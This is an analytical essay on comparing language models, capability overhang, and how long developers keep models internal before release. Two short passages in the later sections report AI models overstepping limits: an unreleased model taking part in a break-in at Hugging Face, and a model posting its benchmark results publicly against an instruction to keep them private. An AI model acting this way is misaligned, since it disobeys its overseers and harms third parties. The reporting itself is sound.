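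### Stanford's test of Anthropic's model

Outsiders had tested an unreleased Anthropic model by the time ChatGPT launched. In November 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models from 12 organisations under one procedure. The models included an unreleased 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI was selling through its API.

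Such comparisons had hardly been possible before. The average model had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and some well-known models had no test in common at all. Liang and colleagues raised the share to 96%. They chose 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a kind of text and a language. The tasks were answering questions, finding relevant passages, summarising, judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments and sorting texts into categories. Wherever possible they measured seven things about each model's performance:

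- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, for example to typing errors
- fairness, for example when the same text appears in another dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The evaluation also included 26 narrower scenarios that tested skills such as knowledge and reasoning. Every model received the same prompts, generally with five worked examples, and nobody tuned the prompts for particular models.

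OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was on sale, ranked first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA ranked second for accuracy and fairness. An unreleased model from Anthropic, a small company at the time, ranked third on both and in the top three for robustness. On accuracy, it beat 27 other models, most of which were available to outsiders in some form.

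The gap between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 varied widely from test to test. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and Anthropic's model came second with 36.2%. On school mathematics problems, OpenAI's model scored 35.0% and Anthropic's at most 16%. On a test of social bias in question answering, OpenAI's model scored 89.5% and Anthropic's at most 40%. Users of a chatbot would notice gaps this large. HELM is good evidence that Anthropic was in the leading group, and fairly good evidence that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

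The result is less decisive for ChatGPT and Claude, because the test used older, related models. Liang and colleagues trace Anthropic's model to a 2021 paper, so it may lack much of the training that Bai and colleagues described in April 2022. OpenAI also kept tuning its models after text-davinci-002. HELM can't show which company's models improved more in the meantime.

Its core tasks also didn't include open-ended conversation, where a user changes the subject, objects to an answer or asks for a shorter one. All the core scenarios were in English. The Stanford team left out PaLM and Gopher, which they expected to be quite accurate, so the comparison doesn't cover Google's best base models. They also didn't prompt models to reason step by step, which they thought might have changed the results.

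Using the same prompts treats every model equally but can still favor some, because different models did best with different formats. On one standard test, Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% when the team presented the answer choices separately, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when they put all the choices in a single prompt, as on an exam paper. Anthropic's model might have done better with prompts that looked like the conversations its developer had in mind, and any of the other models might also have done better with prompts that suited them.

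The tests by Liang and colleagues also gave some evidence about tuning. Apart from some smaller OpenAI models, only the OpenAI and Anthropic models had been tuned to follow instructions. Anthropic's model had a tenth as many parameters as the Microsoft and NVIDIA model but was about as accurate on most scenarios. The bigger model did better where recall of facts mattered, scoring 38.5% to Anthropic's 28.7% on one set of questions that models had to answer from memory. We would expect this pattern if pretraining at scale supplies knowledge and tuning makes a model better at using it. However, the comparison covers very few models, and their developers had not published everything about how they made them.

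The team also found that how well a model predicted text was a poor guide to its accuracy on other tasks, at least among models from different developers. Some of those models had trained on the text they were tested on predicting, which makes the result less certain. But it is still a reason to doubt Pachocki's proposal, four years later, to compare laboratories by their models' prediction error.

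### The Economist's test of LaMDA

With help from a Google engineer, The Economist put the same questions to ChatGPT and to a chatbot that Google had built on LaMDA but not yet launched, for its article *The race of the AI labs heats up*, published on 4 February 2023. It used ten problems from an American mathematics competition and ten reading questions from the SAT, the American school-leavers' exam. It also asked both chatbots for advice on how to invite someone on a first date.

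Google's chatbot beat the other chatbot five to three in mathematics but lost nine to seven in reading. Each gave specific dating advice once and platitudes once. The Economist concluded that neither was clearly superior.

That is a fair reading, but the test was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Dealing the eight correct mathematics answers at random into two sets of ten gives a split at least as uneven as five to three about 65% of the time. Two identical models could easily have produced either result. The magazine also relied on a Google engineer's help, and the article quotes only one example of each kind of question.

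ChatGPT's second attempts are more informative. It seemed to respond better to feedback and corrected a few of its answers on a second try. OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's mathematics on 30 January, so The Economist set another ten questions. Google's chatbot again led by two at first, but this time ChatGPT drew level on its second try. Dialogue tuning should improve a model's ability to correct itself after feedback, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure. Two rounds of ten questions are too few to establish that ChatGPT was better at this, but we would expect this difference if Google's base model was as good as OpenAI's and Google's tuning was behind.

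LeCun told The Economist that nobody was ahead of anybody else "by more than two to six months". This is weaker than his January claim, since it means OpenAI could still have a lead.

### Blind votes and later versions

A larger experiment began in May 2023, when LMSYS, a group of university researchers, opened a website called Chatbot Arena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the pair and the visitor votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. In early 2023, people judging ChatGPT against its rivals knew which answers came from the famous model, and hiding the names removes that serious difficulty.

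The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 by showing people pairs of replies to 5,214 prompts without telling them which model had written which. These people preferred GPT-4's reply on 70.2% of the prompts, which the formula converts to a rating difference of about 149 points. Only the difference matters, so ratings of 1,000 for GPT-3.5 and 1,149 for GPT-4 would mean the same as 1,500 and 1,649. The 57% preference for Anthropic's assistant over the hired writers corresponds to a difference of only 49 points.

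Online Elo, one way to calculate the ratings, adjusts them after each vote. The winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. Another way, the Bradley–Terry method, finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that after more than 240,000 votes, the crowd's preferences agreed well with expert raters'. That makes the ratings a better test of conversation than any exam. But they measure what people like in an answer, and someone who doesn't know the right answer may vote for a confident wrong one.

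The site's starting date is a larger problem for settling the dispute about 2022. It opened two months after Anthropic launched Claude and almost half a year after ChatGPT became public. Votes on Claude, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (Google's successor to PaLM) therefore compare the versions available from May 2023, after their developers had seen what the public liked about ChatGPT. Even a tie between Claude and GPT-3.5 wouldn't show that Anthropic had an equal model internally in summer 2022.

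Every company had changed its models by the time of the 2023 tests. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, another method for making a helpful assistant harmless as well. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in the same week that The Economist was testing it. Since developers usually improve a model before they release it, a 2023 test tends to overstate how good a rival's model was in November 2022. A rival that lost such a test probably had no equal of ChatGPT at that point, but a win doesn't settle whether it did.

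PaLM 2 also gives a reason not to assume that a company sells the models it describes in its papers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on MMLU's 14,042 questions without worked examples. PaLM 2 scored 51% and GPT-3.5 scored 63%, although Google's models had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 in papers from 2022. The change in test procedure may explain some of the difference. Google may also have offered its customers a smaller and cheaper model than the ones its researchers wrote about.

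### Base models, tuned assistants and finished products

For base models, LeCun was largely right about Google and DeepMind. Both had models in 2022 that could match or come close to GPT-3.5 on most published tests, with programming as the main exception. The case for Meta is weaker. HELM included Meta's general base model, OPT, and Liang and colleagues found that it and the other freely downloadable models consistently trailed the restricted ones. HELM also partly supports his claim about "half a dozen startups", because models from Anthropic and Cohere, a startup that sold access to its models, were among the five most accurate of the 30 tested. The other startups he meant remain unidentified.

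The comparison is closer for tuned assistants. Anthropic by April 2022 and DeepMind by September had chatbots trained by broadly the same method as ChatGPT, and paid raters thought well of both, so OpenAI was not the only developer with such an assistant. I think OpenAI's was probably somewhat better, mainly because of the large gaps in HELM and how readily ChatGPT accepted correction, but nobody ran a blind comparison of the November 2022 versions over long conversations, which would have settled the question.

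No rival had a finished product of the same standard. LaMDA's developers were still describing a method, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use. Anthropic had tested its assistant mostly on a small pool of paid workers, about twenty of whom supplied some 80% of its data.

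## Ability already on sale but little used

OpenAI had been selling most of ChatGPT's ability to software developers for months before its release, but few other people had noticed. This could also explain the chatbot's effect, without any secret models at Google or Anthropic.

### What OpenAI sold through its API

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had tuned to do what users asked. OpenAI put an early version on its API in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and made the InstructGPT models the default for API customers on 27 January 2022.

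In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), paid labellers compared replies to prompts that customers had typed. They preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to an untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the researchers added a few examples of instructions being followed to the original model's prompt, the 85% fell to 71%, so a skilled customer could already get some of the benefit from the untuned model. OpenAI likewise wrote that the tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and could teach the model little that was new.

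During 2022 OpenAI moved its API customers to newer models with little publicity. AIwire (2022) noted that the company had not announced GPT-3.5 before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI then described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Customers had already been paying for models in that series, including text-davinci-002, which came first in Stanford's HELM comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later guessed that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for about ten months before the chatbot launched. InstructGPT became the default at the end of January, ten months before ChatGPT's launch, so he may have been counting from then and not from the arrival of GPT-3.5.

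ChatGPT's pre-release gap was at least eight months for the general public, counting from the end of GPT-3.5's training to the chatbot's release in November. The gap was shorter for developers with API accounts, who could use a closely related model for much of that time.

### What the chatbot added

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but mainly changed the data, adding whole conversations that its trainers had written. The older models' training data contained few of these. Of the customers' prompts in the InstructGPT data that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use, 8.4% were chat and 45.6% were requests to write something. They had removed near-duplicates, capped the number of prompts per customer and left out customers' finished applications, so these shares don't measure how much time people spent chatting.

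In Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, Sam Altman recalls that customers built few great businesses on GPT-3, but that people loved talking to it in the "playground", OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, even though it was "terrible at chat". He says this led to ChatGPT. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as saying that his colleagues asked why he was making them launch it.

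Altman has also said that OpenAI kept telling customers to build a dialogue product and expected one of them to do it. But developers recall that for a long time OpenAI's rules barred most of the interesting uses of chatbots. Customers left some of the models' ability unused in those years because they weren't allowed to use it.

OpenAI's other addition was a free web page. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, aptly compared it to the Netscape browser, which introduced most people to the internet in 1994 although browsers had existed since 1990, and to the iPod, which was not the first MP3 player. A free chat page can't have been enough by itself, because Meta had offered one for BlenderBot 3 that August and the public disliked the chatbot. A good model wasn't enough either, since text-davinci-002 had not become famous. ChatGPT was the first public product to combine a free page,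 a strong model and tuning for conversation. OpenAI added the page and the tuning on the same day, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's success which mattered more.

ChatGPT's success also puzzled the people who built it. For MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), a journalist interviewed four of them and got the sense that OpenAI was "still bemused" by it. One of the four, Liam Fedus, said the company had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Engineers who saw their work that way had little reason to expect it to become so popular.

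By some estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Three years later, OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users. The early growth is strong evidence of unmet demand but weak evidence of a jump in ability, since the nearest model on sale the month before was nearly as capable and had attracted far fewer users.

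### Finding ability in a finished model

OpenAI knew that its models could hold a conversation of sorts. Chain-of-thought prompting, however, revealed an ability that developers had not known how to draw out, and it needed no new training.

Testers who wanted a model to solve arithmetic problems used to show it several questions with their answers and then ask a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the solutions to eight example problems step by step, and the model imitated the steps before giving its own answer. This raised text-davinci-002's score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. Any OpenAI customer could have had that improvement by adding worked examples to the prompt and paying for the longer prompt and reply.

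The researchers, who worked at Google, also tested why writing out the steps helped. Asking a model to print a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, did almost nothing, and neither did asking for the reasoning after the answer. The model apparently needed to write the steps in words and use them to reach its answer. It also had to be large. An OpenAI model with 6.7 billion parameters got slightly worse at GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, so the prompt was drawing on an ability that the smaller model lacked.

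Finding such an ability can depend on who looks for it. Wei and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make a model reverse a list of five items. Two of them tried and failed, and a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Without the third person's prompt, they might well have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

A percentage on one test is hard to compare with a percentage on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the gains from many techniques into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power spent on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has three steps:

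1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach the second score without the technique.

The compute-equivalent gain is then C′ / C.

A version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters solved 9.6% of the GSM8K problems with ordinary prompts and 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompts. The full version, with 540 billion parameters, solved only 17.9% with ordinary prompts. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the computing power used in training was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the larger model took about 9 times as much (540 / 62). Chain-of-thought prompts therefore helped the smaller model at least as much as using about 9 times the computing power for training would have. However,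 each answer could take up to ten times as much computing power to produce.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The techniques included web browsers, calculators, programs that let copies of a model work together, and methods for choosing the best of many answers. Where a technique needed extra training, it typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, so many firms besides the developer can afford to find and exploit abilities the developer missed.

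Most of these techniques help with a few tasks, while more pretraining helps with nearly everything, so a gain of 9 on school mathematics does not make a model nine times better trained overall. For InstructGPT, the survey gives a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. This closely resembles the ChatGPT dispute, in which a researcher looking at exam scores could truthfully say that OpenAI had added nothing, while a customer who wanted an email written would have noticed an enormous change.

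Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied largely on the papers that introduced the techniques, and inventors tend to choose tests on which their inventions work. They found a smaller gain from chain-of-thought prompting when they recalculated it for more recent models. All of these figures are now out of date, and users no longer need the prompt, because developers have since trained their models to reason in writing without being asked.

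### OpenAI's overhang of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI reported that 14% of monthly users of its paid Enterprise product had never used reasoning, 12% had never used search, and 19% had never used data analysis. These groups presumably overlap. The company offered the figures as evidence of a "capability overhang" in the term's new sense of unused ability.

Its main evidence was the sevenfold gap in reasoning tokens between heavy and typical subscribers. Heavy subscribers used almost three times as many tokens per message. The rest of the gap presumably comes from their sending more messages, perhaps two or three times as many. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many tokens as the typical subscriber, excluding their work in Codex, its programming tool. The company took this to mean that the sevenfold figure understates the overhang. But people who build language models have unusually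 hard questions for them, which may explain some of the difference.

OpenAI also compared countries. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) wrote that people in some countries use three times as much of the models' reasoning as people in others, and that such differences "already translate into real productivity gains". George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs the OpenAI programme that sells to governments, and his article announced the programme's expansion.

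A serious weakness of the comparison, which OpenAI partly concedes, is that it covers only subscribers to the $20 plan. In a poor country $20 a month is a lot of money, so the people who pay it are likely to be unusually keen. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning in the data. That might show that heavy use doesn't depend on national wealth, as Osborne argues, but we would also see this if only enthusiasts subscribed in those countries.

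In *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, the German technology site heise online objected to the economic conclusion. It accepted that AI can raise a company's productivity, but found nothing in OpenAI's figures to show that AI had done so, let alone that heavier use was the cause. OpenAI also can't see how much people in each country use its competitors' models. The 19% who had never opened the data analysis tool are no better as evidence, because many office workers have no data to analyse.

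OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. This is its closest measure of a benefit, but the workers estimated their own savings. People whose jobs suit the tools would both use them more and save more time, so encouraging everyone else to use them more might achieve very little.

### Why customers might be right to wait

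OpenAI's executives differ somewhat on who is responsible for the gap. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told a conference in February that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as looking things up, or far too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems (Semafor, *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user*, 2026). Fidji Simo, also of OpenAI, put more of the responsibility on AI companies in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. She expected the leader in AI to be whoever turns research into products that are "undeniably useful". That comes close to conceding Benedict Evans's criticism that the product is what's missing.

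Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption may be slow because the models are unreliable or because work is hard to reorganise around them. If so, leaving an ability unused isn't necessarily a waste.

OpenAI's own figures give the reliability argument some support. The company cites a test of 1,320 professional tasks and says frontier models such as its GPT-5.2 could complete about 70% of them to the standard of an industry expert. Newer models have probably improved on that score, but an employer who can't tell in advance which results will fall short has to pay somebody to check them all. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the employer loses little by ignoring the model, even though a benchmark that counts only successful answers would still show a large overhang.

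One of OpenAI's success stories shows what reorganisation involves. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients, estimates that ChatGPT saves her a third of her time. To save that time, she built her own versions of the chatbot and based their answers on national medical guidelines. She still reviews and personalises each reply before a patient sees it. Franke has two clinics of her own, so she could make these changes herself. A doctor in a large hospital would have needed permission from several departments, and might reasonably have decided to wait for a better product. Fortune reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also described advanced tools as only lightly integrated into companies' workflows and decisions, which is what we would expect if reorganisation were the obstacle.

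An experiment could separate these explanations better than usage data can. A company could train a random half of its staff to use the advanced features, then compare the two groups' finished work and the time spent checking and correcting it. If the trained half did much better, ignorance was the main obstacle, and OpenAI is right to call the gap an overhang. If the trained half used far more tokens but produced about the same work, the other half had lost little by not using the features.

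## How long, and how far ahead, models have been kept inside since 2022

Outsiders can study how people use a public model, but for an unreleased one they must rely on scarcer evidence, such as an executive's remark about when training ended or the date an outside tester first got access. This evidence is enough to estimate how long developers have kept several models in-house since ChatGPT, but it is harder to work out how much better those models were than the public ones.

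### Six models with dates

| Model | T0, and what it marks | T1 | Pre-release gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of pretraining | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 at the latest, first reports of the project behind it | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024, "training" | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025, gold-medal-level result | Still months away in August 2025 | Several months |
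| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 at the latest, outside test | Limited release only; the similar Fable 5 in June 2026 | 2 months or more, counting to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 at the latest, published mathematics | September 2026 | At least 1 month |

GPT-4's gap is the best supported of the six, because a second source supports the date that Buck and Anders give for the end of its pretraining. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects statements from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In GPT-4's card, OpenAI wrote that in August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model, which is consistent with that date. But as with ChatGPT, using the end of pretraining as T0 starts the count early, because what OpenAI had that August was not yet the model it sold the following March.

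The figure for o1, OpenAI's first public model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers, is less certain. Buck and Anders count ten months because the project, then known as Q*, existed by November 2023. But Q* may then have been only a method and a promising small model. If T0 is the day OpenAI had a model about as good as the o1 it released, the gap could be much shorter.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2024 that the models in OpenAI's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models*. Her remark supports a shorter gap. If she was right, o1 was not yet much better than the public models three months before its release, and OpenAI spent most of the ten months developing it. But she may have been playing down what OpenAI had. Gary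 Marcus, a critic of language models, took her remark as confirmation that progress from building ever larger models had plateaued. Buck and Anders judge that o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole estimate rests on one sentence. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had by then released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, roughly seven and three months before he spoke. The possible gaps are:

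- for the June version, from 9 − 7 = 2 months to 12 − 7 = 5 months
- for the October version, from 9 − 3 = 6 months to 12 − 3 = 9 months

He didn't make clear which version he meant or whether "training" included post-training. A two-month gap would make Anthropic much faster than OpenAI was with GPT-4, and a nine-month gap would make it slower, so the remark can't be used as evidence of a trend.

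An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, but *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, said the public would not get the olympiad model for months. The paper described this as part of a wider pattern in which companies increasingly keep AI systems considerably ahead of public ones for internal use. The model is a good example of a long gap, though it may have been an experiment rather than a finished product that OpenAI was holding back.

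The public learned about Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities well before getting access to a similar model. According to Buck and Anders, Anthropic published evaluation results about a month after it began using the model internally. It had no plan to release the model generally, but gave selected outsiders access. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, evaluated an early version in March 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, at least two months after it began using Mythos internally.

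Only a minimum is known for GPT-6 Astra's gap. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published work on ten open problems that an internal version of Astra had helped to solve, according to Computertrends' *OpenAI vydává GPT-6 Astra*, so OpenAI must have had that version by July, and possibly earlier. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that had made headlines for its mathematics in May. It also describes a "pre-release model", more capable than the public GPT-5.6 Sol, that took part in a break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. The gap grows to about seven weeks if the July model was an early Astra, and to about four months if the May model was.

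OpenAI's release in September didn't make all of Astra's abilities public either, so T1 for its cyber skills came later than the launch. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI offered Astra first to selected organisations, then to paying users over the following days, and had built it to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI planned a less restricted version for defensive work.

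### Models that never came out

A table of released models leaves out those that developers trained and then shelved. The best-documented case may be Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had been expected to launch in 2024. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, Bloomberg wrote in November that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the previous Opus, but not by as much as its size and cost warranted, and analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote a month later that it had performed well.

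Both reports can be right, since a model can be good and still cost too much to sell. In that case, the public lacked it for commercial reasons. The developer might still use it in its own work, so it would count as internal capability even if nobody meant to keep it secret.

The Algorithmic Bridge proposed, as what it called "pure speculation", that OpenAI already had GPT-5 in January 2025 and was withholding it because using it internally was more valuable than selling it. OpenAI's later figures on pretraining offer little support for this. Mowshowitz reads them as showing only a small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. On that reading, if OpenAI had a secret model far beyond GPT-4 in pretraining, it must have kept that model out of its products for all of 2025.

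### Whether the gap was shrinking

By the spring of 2026, Buck and Anders believed that AI companies generally released models soon after training and evaluating them. They attributed this to competition, saying OpenAI's lead from ChatGPT had shrunk so much that the company "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months anymore".

The dates of outside testing give some support. A developer must have a working model on the day it gives a tester access, so that day is the latest possible T0. The time from then until release is a minimum gap:

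| Model | First dated outside access | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1 (the small version) | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
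| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

Except for GPT-5.5's release date, these dates come from miclchen's collection, which an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. The GPT-5.5 date comes from *GPT 6*, a running log of statements about OpenAI's models. The log also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who on 2 April described GPT-5.5 as a new pretrained base that drew on "maybe two years' worth of research". OpenAI had therefore finished at least most of pretraining, the expensive stage, three weeks before launch.

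These intervals are much shorter than the one for GPT-4, for which OpenAI was recruiting testers seven months ahead. But a short period of outside access may only mean that the developer called its testers late, so it is risky to infer that models are now kept inside for less time. METR got the small version of o1 fifteen days before launch, though OpenAI had been working on the project for at least ten months. Anthropic described the testing of Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

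By 2025, developers were probably releasing routine product updates faster than OpenAI had released GPT-4. Models built on a new approach, such as o1 and the olympiad model, still spent many months in-house.

In 2026 developers began to hold back models for safety reasons on a larger scale. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users. Transformer reports that in July OpenAI pulled back the model known for its mathematics, after the model had, among other things, posted its benchmark results on the public internet despite an instruction to keep them private. By November, according to Mills, both companies were struggling to make their best internal models safe enough to release.

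Buck and Anders had expected gaps to widen again if a company pulled far ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, since it would then feel less pressure to release anything. The events of 2026 fit this only loosely, because two rivals were holding models back at once and neither had stopped competing for customers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 to 17 November. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI also credited the sharp improvement in its pretraining that year mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

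Frequent launches do not close the gap between released and internal models if the next model is already running internally. On 22 November, five days after launching GPT-6.2, OpenAI published pretraining figures that included a better internal model.

### Converting months into capability

A month's delay matters more when models are improving quickly. Two public trends allow a rough conversion.

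The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch found that the best model's score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. At that rate, a gap of g months equals 15 × g / 12 points, so a three-month gap equals 3.75 points.

The second is METR's time horizon. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model g months ahead can handle tasks 2^(g/d) times as long. METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, while more recent estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

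| Gap | ECI points | Task length, doubling every 7 months | Task length, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | × 1.10 | × 1.19 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | × 1.35 | × 1.68 |
| 7 months | 8.75 | × 2.00 | × 3.36 |
| 10 months | 12.5 | × 2.69 | × 5.66 |

If the best public model can complete two-hour tasks half the time, an internal model three months ahead would complete tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes at the same rate on the slower trend, and 3 hours 20 minutes on the faster one. A company that always waits three months to release a model therefore gets further ahead of the public when progress speeds up.

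These figures are averages, and the actual gap varies over time. Suppose Alder, the invented firm from earlier, finishes a better model every six months and releases each one three months later. For three months, its staff have a model half a year better than the public's, worth 7.5 points on the index. After the release, the gap is zero until the next model is ready. The average over the year is 3.75 points, but the gap at any moment is either 7.5 points or zero. Two employees could therefore honestly describe the company as far ahead of its products or level with them, depending on the month they were asked.

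The conversion also assumes that the hidden model lies on the public trend and is equally far ahead at everything. GPT-6 Astra allows a check. In August 2026 OpenAI's staff had some version of Astra while the public had GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference between the two on OpenAI's tests approximates the distance that month:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
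| Analysing programs without their source code (SRE-Bench, one attempt) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Working in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Operating a computer through its screen (part of OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Finding hard-to-locate facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 90.4% | 91.5% |

Engadget and Computertrends relay these figures from OpenAI, which ran ExploitBench without the safeguards it puts on the public version. OpenAI released the two models a little under two months apart. The web-search score barely changed between them, partly because it was already near the top of the scale, while the score for analysing programs rose by 32 points. A two-month lead therefore made much more difference for attacking or defending software than for looking up facts. The internal version from August may also have been weaker than the one OpenAI released.

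### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

Until November 2026, outsiders had no series of measurements that covered a leading developer's public and internal models together. Pachocki then published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, the score is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

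A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then e^(−L) converts the score back into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean):

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which underlay the first ChatGPT | About 0.99 | 37% |
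| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly 0.82 | 44% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects new abilities next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes indirectly from Microsoft. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as reporting 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman put in the "same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

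Pachocki described the 0.68 to 0.70 range as still to come, so OpenAI's best internal model in November presumably scored between 0.70 and 0.76. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap to the next internal model. If GPT-6.2 lies between GPT-5.6 Sol and that internal model, the internal model was less than 0.12 ahead of what the public had. That lead could be as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 0.08, or much smaller.

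Such a difference is hard to translate into ability because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model could not predict everything that comes next in a text. According to Mint, Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. The published numbers are consistent with a floor of either 0.6 or 0.3. At 0.6, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. At 0.3, each step would remove only about an eighth.

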